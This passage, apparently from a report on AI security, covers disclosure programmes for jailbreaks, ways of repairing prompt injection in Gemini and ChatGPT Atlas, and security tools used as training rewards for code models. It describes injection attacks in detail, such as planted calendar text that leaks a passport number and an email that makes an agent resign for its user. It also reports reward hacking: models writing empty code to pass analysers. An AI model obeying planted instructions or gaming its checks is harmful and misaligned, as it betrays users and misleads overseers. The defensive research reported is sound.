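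The policies accepted reports of some flaws far more often than others: model extraction (copying a model through its answers) 90% of the time and prompt injection 71%, but harmful outputs only 45% and jailbreaks 27%. These rates can't describe all 264 companies, because 216 of them never mentioned AI. They suggest that a report about our email assistant would have a much better chance of being accepted than one about a chatbot's dangerous advice. Yet Piao and colleagues compared the policies with a database of 1,130 AI incidents and found that most of the incidents involved unsafe content.

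Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% promised researchers protection from legal action, compared with 18% of policies that didn't mention AI. This protection matters because testing a model for harmful answers often breaks its terms of use.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute tried to improve such programmes in September 2025. The institute's *From bugs to bypasses* introduces their joint work on "safeguard bypasses", a term that includes jailbreaks. Professional Security reported that they drew on the NCSC's existing guidance for software flaws and the institute's experience judging a public competition to attack agents.

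Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports advice that a developer should define clearly what counts as a success, deal with the weaknesses it can find itself before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track, share and reproduce. The advice includes warnings that sorting the reports may take considerable work and that a disclosure programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. It leaves some difficult questions open, including how to rate a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used. The same weakness might be trivial in a chatbot that recommends hotels and serious in an assistant that can send contracts.

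Making a report reproducible takes extra care when results vary. For the email assistant, the report should contain the shortened email, the model's version and settings, a copy of the test mailbox, and the number of leaks, such as 14 in 50 runs. A developer who tries that email only twice has about an even chance of seeing no leak, and may then close the report.

Some developers now run programmes for reporting jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compared the main ones in August 2026.

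| Programme | Accepts | Reward | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weapons bounty | Jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from approved applicants | Bounty | No, a confidentiality agreement covers everything |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | The same subjects, from approved applicants | Bounty | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
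| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyberattack jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, from anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Conventional security flaws, with jailbreaks excluded | None for jailbreaks | Not applicable |

The confidentiality agreements make it difficult to judge the bounty programmes, because outsiders can't see how many jailbreaks participants found, how severe they were or how long the developers took to fix them. Google has defended leaving jailbreaks out of its programme by arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it refers people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found no way to describe a method of attack. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences need only a few examples to block a whole family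 of jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper had a worse experience with SpaceXAI. In October 2025 he emailed the company's safety address about a universal jailbreak (one that works on many kinds of harmful request), with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report, but the company had told researchers to use that address.

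Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their severity rules, accept reports all year round, share findings with one another, and narrow the confidentiality agreements. Finders would still keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and could alert governments and other affected developers immediately. For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them consistently, notify every affected developer at once and publish statistics. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and governments, and Barton-Cooper has searched for jailbreaks himself, so both have an interest in better terms for testers. Developers have the opposite interest, since a company that grades jailbreaks of its own product has a reason to rate them low.

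### When several developers share a flaw

When a researcher reports a flaw privately to one developer, other companies' models can remain vulnerable. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a technique for extracting a model's training data. OpenAI patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had it too. Under current bounty agreements, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may not be allowed to warn others whose models it also works on.

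Publishing the full attack would alert everyone, including criminals. In conventional disclosure, the danger falls once a patch is available. A developer that hosts its own model can at least change the service for everyone, but nobody can recall an open model already downloaded by thousands of people. If the weakness has no complete fix, the attack may still work when a fixed publication deadline arrives.

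Researchers can publish the class of failure early, so that other developers know what to test for, and withhold the instance, the working text of the attack, until the affected companies have had time to respond. The disclosure of EchoLeak roughly followed this pattern. The general technique was already public, Aim Labs kept the specific attack private for months, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

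The weakness of this compromise is that a general description may be all an attacker with a fuzzer needs. Secrecy is therefore more useful when the attack is harder to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Hiding one of those jailbreaks protects very little. A jailbreak that took a specialist months to develop is a better candidate for a long delay.

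The dispute over treating AI as software extends to whether AI needs its own reporting bodies. The best argument for separate bodies is that existing centres lack some of the necessary expertise. Judging whether a model's answer would help someone make a chemical weapon takes a chemist, and the report may contain information that few people should see. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers combine AI flaws with ordinary ones, so splitting the reports between two systems would hide the connection. The attack on ChatGPT Agent supports their argument, since the product's conventional flaws looked harmless until testers added a prompt injection. Sinha and Grimes have a stake in the dispute, because they work at the Software Engineering Institute, which runs the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the main body for coordinating software disclosures since 1988.

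In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond. But it suggests that one organisation could receive all reports and pass the few that need a chemist or biologist to outside specialists. A leak from the email assistant would need neither, and CERT/CC could handle it much like any other software flaw.

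## Repairing a failure in a model

Unlike the image parser, the email assistant's model has no faulty lines of code to change, and the settings that produced a leak also produce its useful behaviour. The developers can instead change the model's instructions, filter its inputs or outputs, retrain it, or remove a permission that the attack needs. The times below are rough estimates.

| Repair | On the email assistant | Speed | Reach | Main side effect |
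|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Tell the model not to obey requests found in emails | Minutes | Every email, but the model may not comply | Refuses some legitimate requests to share information |
| Add a filter | Block suspicious emails or tool calls | Hours to days | Attacks that the filter recognises | Blocks some harmless mail or actions |
| Retrain the model | Train it on planted emails paired with good responses | Days to weeks | Uncertain until somebody tests it | Can change unrelated behaviour |
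| Remove a permission | Make the mail program reject contracts sent to unknown addresses | Hours to days | Any wording, but only that exit | The user loses a feature or has to approve more actions |

A company that rents its model from another developer may be unable to retrain it, but can usually make the other repairs itself.

### Instructions and filters

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared eight instructions and filters meant to defend Google's Gemini 2.0. In the test, the user's passport number came up in a conversation, and the user later asked the model to summarize a calendar invitation. An attacker had planted text in the invitation telling the model to copy the number into the event's description, where the attacker could read it.

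The researchers used three automated methods to search for attack wordings that worked. They first searched against the undefended model and tried the resulting attacks on each defence, then searched again with the defence in place. For five of the defences, the table gives the highest success rate that any of the three methods achieved.

| Defence | Attacks found without it | Attacks found against it |
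|---|---|---|
| Description and examples of injections, placed before the untrusted text | 68% | 98% |
| Warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text | 6% | 11% |
| Filter that blocks improbable strings of words | 99.8% | 75% |
| Second model that reads the untrusted text and the response | 68% | 15% |
| Second model that reads only the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3% |

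Shi and colleagues think the warning worked better than the description mainly because the warning came last. But the warning forbids something users sometimes want, so an assistant given it might refuse to send a passport number to the user's own travel agent.

The last filter did best, probably because it never reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can't mislead it directly. The test was also easy for this filter, because a request for a summary gives the model no reason to write a passport number anywhere. If a user tells the assistant to "deal with my inbox", sending a contract could look reasonable. Shi and colleagues say the warning and the filters that use a second model are probably too well suited to this simple test.

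Two of the filters in the table did worse against the old attacks than against the new ones. The researchers suspect that a defended model sometimes gives the search poor feedback, which makes the search less effective without making the model safer. A team should therefore try both kinds of attack and rely on the worse result.

Filters can also block a lot of harmless mail. On an earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a filter that read the untrusted text wrongly flagged 82% of summaries of emails that contained no attack. Results on that model were often the opposite of those on Gemini 2.0, so developers should retest their instructions and filters whenever the model changes.

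A filter is like a rule in a web application firewall, which sits in front of a website and blocks requests that match known attacks. Security teams use these rules so that they have time to repair the code. A filter can also give the email assistant's team time to make a repair, but if no complete repair follows, they will have to maintain the filter indefinitely.

Attackers have also learned to avoid suspicious wording. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and claims that the assistant is fully authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. OpenAI says that filters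 on incoming text usually miss such attacks because recognising them is like recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

A developer can repair a filter against one specific attack or against a whole class of attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers got past the company's jailbreak filters by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the text. Anthropic patched that weakness. When the testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

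### Removing the permission

OpenAI recommends designing products so that a successful prompt injection does little harm. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker to spot dishonest customers, but also uses software that caps the refunds, because some will deceive the worker anyway.

OpenAI decides where such limits belong by looking for paths from a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, to a sink, an action that is dangerous in the wrong context. Taint analysis uses the same idea. One result is Safe Url, a check designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

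In the earlier example of 40 planted emails, blocking messages to unknown addresses stopped 31 of the attacks, regardless of wording. The other nine used calendar invitations, which need a separate rule. The developers could ask the user to approve each message instead of blocking it, but a user who sees fifty requests a day will soon approve them without reading them.

Removing a permission does not make the model harder to manipulate. An email assistant that only has permission to read mail could still follow a planted instruction to leave a bank's fraud warning out of a summary. To fix failures like this, developers have to change the model's behaviour.

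### Attacking, retraining and attacking again

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes an automated loop in which a language model attacks the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. OpenAI trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The attacker writes a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the instruction several times before submitting a final version, and learns from whether that version succeeds.

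OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the attacks that currently work, and the attacker searches for new ones. Outsiders don't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses before they do.

In one demonstration, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI used this attack to strengthen Atlas and released a retrained agent to all Atlas users. It also used records of attacks to improve the monitoring, instructions and safeguards around the model. The announcement is evidence that the loop finds serious failures, but it gives no success rates from before or after the retraining, so it doesn't show how well the loop repairs them.

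Google DeepMind published figures for its own version, which it used to train Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues first generated varied conversations involving different tools and kinds of private information. They used their three search methods to find successful attacks, which a language model adapted into many thousands more. To get examples of good behaviour, they added the warning to the prompt. They then used the filter that compares a response with the user's request to remove any responses that still followed the planted instruction. They trained the model on the remaining responses and also applied reinforcement learning.

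The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, to test whether the model would apply what it had learned to a tool it hadn't been trained on. The table shows the success rates of new attacks developed separately against each version.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which repeatedly rewrites the most promising attacks | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
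| Actor-Critic, in which one model proposes attacks and another suggests improvements | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search, which adds random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall is about 47 percentage points, with a range of 5 to 99. The new model resisted strings of random tokens very well, even with the calendar tool. Attacks in ordinary language remained dangerous, and TAP still succeeded almost every time in the calendar test.

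The model had seemed much more robust when tested with old attacks. Shi and colleagues replayed attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools left out of the training, and the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new attacks.

Even the results with new attacks don't isolate the effect of retraining, because Gemini 2.5 differed from its predecessor in many other ways. The researchers suspect that its greater general ability made it more vulnerable to attacks written in ordinary language, since a model that is better at following instructions may also be more likely to follow an attacker's. They used the same three search methods to create the training data and to test the retrained model, and they acknowledge that they can't quantify its protection against other methods.

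When the researchers added the warning to Gemini 2.5, TAP's success rate in the calendar test fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 had been 10.8%, so the warning provided most of the protection in this test and the retraining added little. This supports the researchers' advice to use several layers of defence.

OpenAI has since extended its loop with an attacking model, introduced in *GPT‑Red*, that it used in training GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red's injections, that GPT-5.6 is much more robust, and that its latest models score close to the maximum on commonly used robustness tests. Those tests can no longer show which of these models is safer. GPT-Red is a harder test, but a model trained against it has had practice with its methods, so attacks from an unrelated source would be better evidence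 of robustness.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Developers have also begun to automate the design of repairs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to repair ten failures in small open models, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and deception. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and shared the result with the others. The rules barred agents from using test data or answers from a stronger model.

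The score was based on the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each of three to five benchmarks:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that resists 60% of injections before training and 80% afterwards has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by making large gains on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

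For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark withheld from the agents. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every comparison, reduced the failure in simulated conversations. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In experiments on sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief), the complete system closed 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another.

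The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures that the researchers proposed fixes for. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which inflates it.

The check for side effects was lenient. A method failed it only if the retrained model's confidence interval on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following was entirely below the original model's, so a real loss could go undetected if the test had too few questions. In the experiments on larger models, but not in the others, a method also failed if it increased refusals of harmless requests.

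Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only on failures that somebody can already measure, and that their benchmarks are imperfect substitutes for real use. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the email assistant's developers might repair the model in March and lose the repair in April when they train it to write better replies.

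Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that automated research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. They are mainly concerned with work that is hard to supervise, but errors can also go unnoticed in the benchmarks for problems with measurable outcomes, which Chen and colleagues deliberately chose. If a benchmark's oracle misses leaks through calendar invitations, hundreds of automated experiments could produce a high score without fixing that leak.

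### How to check a repair

If the team retrains the assistant on planted emails made to look like they came from the legal department, the team should run several checks.

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original email: leaks | 60% | 0% |
| New rewordings of that email: leaks | 55% | 4% |
| Tricks kept out of the training: leaks | 40% | 33% |
| Best email from a fresh adaptive search: leaks | 90% | 85% |
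| Ordinary tasks: completed correctly | 94% | 93% |
| Legitimate requests to send a contract: refused | 1% | 12% |

The third and fourth rows show that the model has mostly learned to resist one trick, although the first two rows alone suggest an excellent repair. The model has also started refusing harmless requests from its own user. The team would miss these refusals if its ordinary tasks were all summaries and meeting requests, so the team also needs to test harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as sending a contract to the company's new outside lawyer.

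OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. These are the right two things to measure, but the claim comes from the developer.

If the team uses the original email in training, the assistant's later response to it is weaker evidence that the failure has been repaired. If the assistant no longer obeys the email, the training had an effect, but the model may have learned only to recognise that text. A programmer could repair the image parser just as narrowly by adding a line that rejects only the forty-byte file. A reviewer would notice that line, but nobody can find a narrow repair by reading a model's parameters. The email is still useful as a regression test because a later failure would show that the repair had been lost.

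The team therefore has to keep some attacks out of training. In the earlier example, the 40 emails used seven different tricks. If the team held out ten emails at random, most of them would probably use tricks that also appeared in the training emails. The team would learn more by choosing two of the seven tricks and holding out every email that uses either one. It could also hold out a whole tool, as Google DeepMind did with the calendar.

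Held-out tests lose value as developers use them to make decisions. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so their final test was the simulated conversations, which had played no part in that choice. If the email team tries twenty repairs and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that score is probably partly luck, and the team needs fresh attacks to judge the chosen repair.

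OpenAI says it ran regression tests on GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing, then ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest attacking models.

### Whether some flaws are unpatchable

Sinha and colleagues base their comparison with Spectre and the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) on the claim that many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix. They point out that researchers have spent more than a decade studying small changes to images that make a model mislabel them, with little progress on robustness. Shi and colleagues say the current academic consensus is that training alone can't fully solve this kind of problem, and OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

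These statements apply to the class of attack, not to every instance of it. Nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose model that reads untrusted text and never follows an instruction planted in it. It is therefore reasonable to call the flaw unpatchable in the model today, though ordinary code can block some of the harms the model could cause. That judgement covers only known methods, since failed attempts don't prove that a repair is impossible.

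Like the email assistant's failure, Spectre comes from a useful feature. Modern processors predict what a program will do next and start the work early, which makes them faster but can leave traces that reveal secret data. Preventing all predictions would make the processor much slower. Similarly, the email assistant is useful partly because it can act on what it reads. A user may want it to do what a colleague asks in a message, so its developers can't simply train it to ignore every request in an email.

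However, the comparison makes AI repairs look more dependable than they are. Engineers understand how Spectre works and can explain why a countermeasure blocks a particular version of it. Developers who retrain a model have test results but usually no such explanation, so they have less reason to expect the repair to hold against a slightly different attack.

BGP, the protocol networks use to tell one another which internet addresses they can reach, is a weaker parallel. Its original design had no way to check whether those claims were true. Engineers know how to add checks, but thousands of independent organisations have to adopt them. The email assistant's developer, by contrast, can change the product for every customer within a day but has no complete repair to install.

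Sinha and colleagues recommend designing AI systems to stay secure even when the model fails. Shi and colleagues cite one example, CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted component. Sinha and colleagues see an opportunity to adopt such designs because companies are not yet locked into insecure ones the way the internet is locked into BGP. This opportunity may shrink as more businesses depend on agents with broad permissions.

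OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which also persist despite decades of countermeasures. The Decoder calls the comparison misleading. One important difference is that an email that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others, whereas employees may not all fall for the same scam.

Developers can make attacks harder even without a complete repair. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute repeatedly tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them after each round. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding. Losing an account is a weaker deterrent against attacks on our assistant, because an attacker who sends planted emails needs no account with its developer and can change email addresses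 after each attempt.

The team can therefore close the report on an individual email once the repair passes its checks, but it should keep a report open for prompt injection in general and test for it in every release.

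## Security tools as a training signal for models that write code

Developers increasingly use language models to write software, including code such as the email assistant's mail and database functions. Much of this code works but is not secure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek et al., 2026) evaluated programs by 32 models using both ordinary tests and attacks. Newer models wrote more code that passed both, but all seven model families produced working programs that were vulnerable to the attacks.

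A compiler, static analyser, fuzzer, memory checker or exploit test can automatically check a program written by a model. Developers can return the result to the model as text so that it tries again, or turn the result into a reward that is used to update the model's weights. With either method, the model may produce code that passes the tool's checks but isn't secure.

### One flaw, two routes

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that finds a client's contracts in a database, and the model writes this:

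```python
def find_contracts(db, client):
    query = "SELECT title FROM contracts WHERE client = '" + client + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function works for most names. But if someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as the name, the condition is true for every row and the function returns every client's contracts. A static analyser can find this SQL injection flaw by tracing `client` to the database call. An exploit test can find it by entering the same name and checking which contracts come back.

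On the text route, the harness adds the finding to the model's prompt. This can be the tool's own warning, or a second model can first explain the warning and suggest a repair, an option that *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) explores. The model might then replace the last two lines of the function:

```python
    query = "SELECT title FROM contracts WHERE client = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (client,)).fetchall()
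```

The database now treats the whole name as data. The harness runs the tools again and stops when they find nothing, or after a fixed number of attempts. The weights stay the same, so the model may make the same mistake in its next task.

In the reward approach, the model writes several versions of the function and the harness scores each one. A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the model's weights to make above-average versions more likely. The model never receives the warning, but after enough tasks it should write the safe query on the first attempt.

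### Why an absence of warnings is a poor reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, introduced a method called REAL, which combines two scores:

reward = α × security + (1 − α) × function

Security is 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise. Function is the share of unit tests (small checks of expected behaviour) that the program passes. The developer chooses α, a weight between 0 and 1. Here are invented results for our function with α set to 0.5.

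| Version | Unit tests passed | Warnings | Reward for no warnings alone | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the flaw | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Empty function | 0 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always returns an empty list | 2 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Safe query | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Same flaw, inside a helper function that the analyser doesn't follow | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

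If the reward depends only on avoiding warnings, the empty function scores as well as the safe query and is much easier to write. The combined reward averages 0.72, so GRPO reinforces the two versions that score 1.0. Multiplying the two scores instead of averaging them would lower the original and the empty function to 0 and the empty list to 0.2. Neither formula can penalise the hidden flaw, because the analyser never reports it.

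In early experiments, Yao and colleagues saw a model learn to produce empty code or comments. Later, a model with 0.5 billion parameters trained only on the analyser's verdict passed the analyser on 93% of tasks, but its pass rate on unit tests fell from 13% to 7%. Training only on unit tests also did harm. On a set of database tasks, it reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the analyser from 88% to 6%. When the same model was trained with the combined reward, 86% of its programs passed both checks.

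Another way to discourage empty programs is to give the full reward only for an answer that contains secure code, as Liu, Diwan and colleagues do in *PurpCode* (2025). Insecure code earns 0, and a refusal earns 0.8 because the model should refuse malicious requests. Rewarding refusals could teach a model to refuse any difficult task, so the training also includes harmless requests that it has to answer.

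*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du et al., 2026) describes SecCoderX, a training method. Its 24,000 training prompts have no unit tests, so SecCoderX compares each program with the one the model wrote before training and penalises large differences in length. Under its formula, an empty program scores −3, an unchanged insecure program scores 2, and a secure program with nearly the same structure scores almost 8. This prevents empty answers, but it rewards resemblance to the original program, which may not have worked.

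### Comparing the tools

The tools differ in what they detect and in how easily a program can satisfy them.

| Tool | False alarms | Flaws it misses | Cost per program | How an insecure program can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Very few | Most security flaws | Very low | By compiling |
| Static analyser | Common | Any that match none of its rules | Low if the harness checks programs in batches | By putting the flaw in a form the rules don't cover |
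| Model that reads the code | Common | Varies by model | One model response | By looking careful |
| Fuzzer with a memory checker | Few | Any that cause no memory error, including SQL injection | Many runs | By failing only on inputs the fuzzer didn't try |
| Exploit test | Few if the test is sound | Any that its attacks don't trigger | A few runs, plus the work of writing attacks | By blocking only the tested attacks |

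*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these differences on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks that tests both function and security. CodeQL missed 66% of the insecure cases and wrongly flagged 18% of the secure ones. GPT-5.2, judging from the source code, missed 28% and wrongly flagged 50%.

Their own system, FALCON, runs the program. An attacking model writes scripts that call the program with hostile inputs, and the harness records what happens. Fixed rules then check for signs of harm, such as the contents of a forbidden file appearing in the output. These rules missed 2.6% of insecure cases and wrongly flagged 2.3% of secure ones. However, the researchers gave them the benchmark's test inputs, which CodeQL did not have, so the figures measure how well the rules detect a successful attack, not how often FALCON would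 find one.

An attacking script can also fake its evidence, for example by opening the forbidden file itself and reporting a leak. FALCON therefore checks that the program under test caused the effect. In one set of experiments, its checks rejected 11% of scripts.

Researchers disagree about how slow static analysis is. Wu and colleagues considered it too slow for reinforcement learning, which can require thousands of results at each step, and noted that many analysers accept only code that compiles. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) rates the time it takes as low. Batching may explain much of the difference. Liu and colleagues found that starting Amazon's CodeGuru analyser separately for each program caused unacceptable delays, but that it could check thousands of programs in under a minute when they submitted them together.

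Missed flaws are a bigger problem than cost because a model learns little from a tool that flags almost nothing. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) proposes a reward that gives 60% of the weight to unit tests and 40% to Bandit, an analyser for Python. In its pilot evaluation, Bandit found no flaws in any program, so every program got the same full score for security, which can't teach a model to prefer one program to another.

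### Results from second attempts

Le and colleagues compared four kinds of text feedback on CWEval. GPT-5.4-mini wrote each program and had up to five rounds to improve it. The table shows how much the programs improved, in percentage points, as measured by each source of feedback and by hidden tests of function and security.

| Source of feedback | Improvement by its own verdict | Improvement on hidden tests |
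|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Model that reads the code | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Tests written by a model, with expected results | 11.8 | −1.7 |

CodeQL's feedback helped a little, and its results did not overstate the gain. The model that read the code reported a large improvement, but the hidden tests detected none.

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) found a similar discrepancy with static analysers. They used tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions, which should favour this kind of feedback. Methods guided by an analyser significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons. Security improved significantly in only 2 of them, according to a separate judge that the researchers had checked against human labels.

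Their most efficient method stops the model as soon as a line triggers a warning from the analyser, deletes that line and everything after it, and adds the warning to the prompt. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, this raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own code without an analyser raised it to 63.5%, but used about 18 times as much output text as a single attempt, compared with 1.7 times for the analyser method. The analyser's main benefit here was therefore that the model generated less text.

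Models also followed warnings that were wrong for the task. In one benchmark, the program had to accept connections from other machines, but the analyser flagged the setting that allowed this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions gave the task priority over the warning. The exploit tests could no longer reach the server, so the programs appeared harder to attack even though they were useless.

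### What the training studies measured

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model, on 655 programming tasks and tested it on another 164. Before training, 11% of its programs passed both the unit tests and the analyser. Fine-tuning on examples of correct, secure solutions raised this to 46%, and REAL raised it to 62%. Programs from the model trained with REAL passed the unit tests less often than the fine-tuned model's (76% against 87%) but passed the analyser much more often.

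The analyser that supplied the training reward also graded these results. The same problem affects another finding from the same study, that training on the analyser's verdicts worked better than training on security tests. The analyser graded both models, which gave an advantage to the one trained on its verdicts.

Liu and colleagues used a wider range of graders. They first fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on examples of reasoning through security rules, then trained it using GRPO with rewards from CodeGuru, unit tests and language-model judges. They compared their method with two earlier ones, SafeCoder and ProSec. The scores are percentages.

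| Test | Grader | Before training | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| Prompts from red teams | CodeGuru | 47.9 | 67.9 | 58.0 | 79.3 |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 98.4 |
| CWEval, Python tasks | Tests of function and security, plus CodeQL | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

PurpCode's large gains are on tests graded only by an analyser, and for two of those tests CodeGuru had also supplied the training reward. On CWEval, which also checks whether the code works, the model gained four points. Every CWEval score in the table is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that the test has 25 tasks and that the model gained one program. It had already reached 52% before reinforcement learning began.

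SafeCoder's results show that an analyser's verdict can be misleading. SafeCoder scored 98% on CodeLMSec but lowered the CWEval score from 48% to 20%. Liu and colleagues attribute much of its apparent security to unnecessary refusals. PurpCode avoided this problem, and its scores on two tests of ordinary programming changed by less than three points.

Wu and colleagues used a language model they had trained to detect vulnerabilities to provide the reward, and graded the results with other tools. They report a relative improvement of about 10% in a score that combines security and function, or 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points across their three models. On CWEval alone, the score rose from 32.9% to 34.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and fell from 19.0% to 18.1% for CodeLlama-7B. These changes are small, but SafeCoder and ProSec lowered the CWEval score for all three models.

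Le and colleagues ran the best test of the rewards. They reused REAL's training tasks and unit tests and changed only the source of the security score. One alternative was *SecCodePRM* (2026), a language model trained to score code security. None of the rewards used the tests that graded the 164 held-out tasks. The table shows the percentage of programs that both worked and were secure, averaged over three training runs.

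| Source of the security reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's analyser | 38.8 | 57.1 |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5 | 54.5 |
| REAL's analyser and SecCodePRM | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| FALCON | 49.3 | 68.7 |
| FALCON and one of the others | 52.0 and 57.3 | 70.9 and 77.3 |

When the smaller model trained on REAL's analyser or SecCodePRM alone, its reward kept rising while its score on the hidden tests for secure, working code eventually fell. Combining the two rewards did not help, but adding evidence from attacks to either one did.

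The analyser's reward was still useful for the larger model. With it, the model scored 57% on hidden tests, not far below the 62% that Yao and colleagues reported with their own analyser as the grader, though the two studies used different training algorithms. FALCON's 12-point advantage amounts to about 19 of the 164 tasks.

FALCON's designers ran this comparison themselves. The hidden tests run the code, as FALCON does, which may favour FALCON over tools that only read code. To save time, the designers wrote the attack scripts once, before training. A model could learn to withstand those scripts but remain vulnerable to others, just as the defences Nasr and colleagues examined withstood fixed attacks but failed against adaptive ones. Le and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest generating new scripts periodically.

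### Why code is a favourable case

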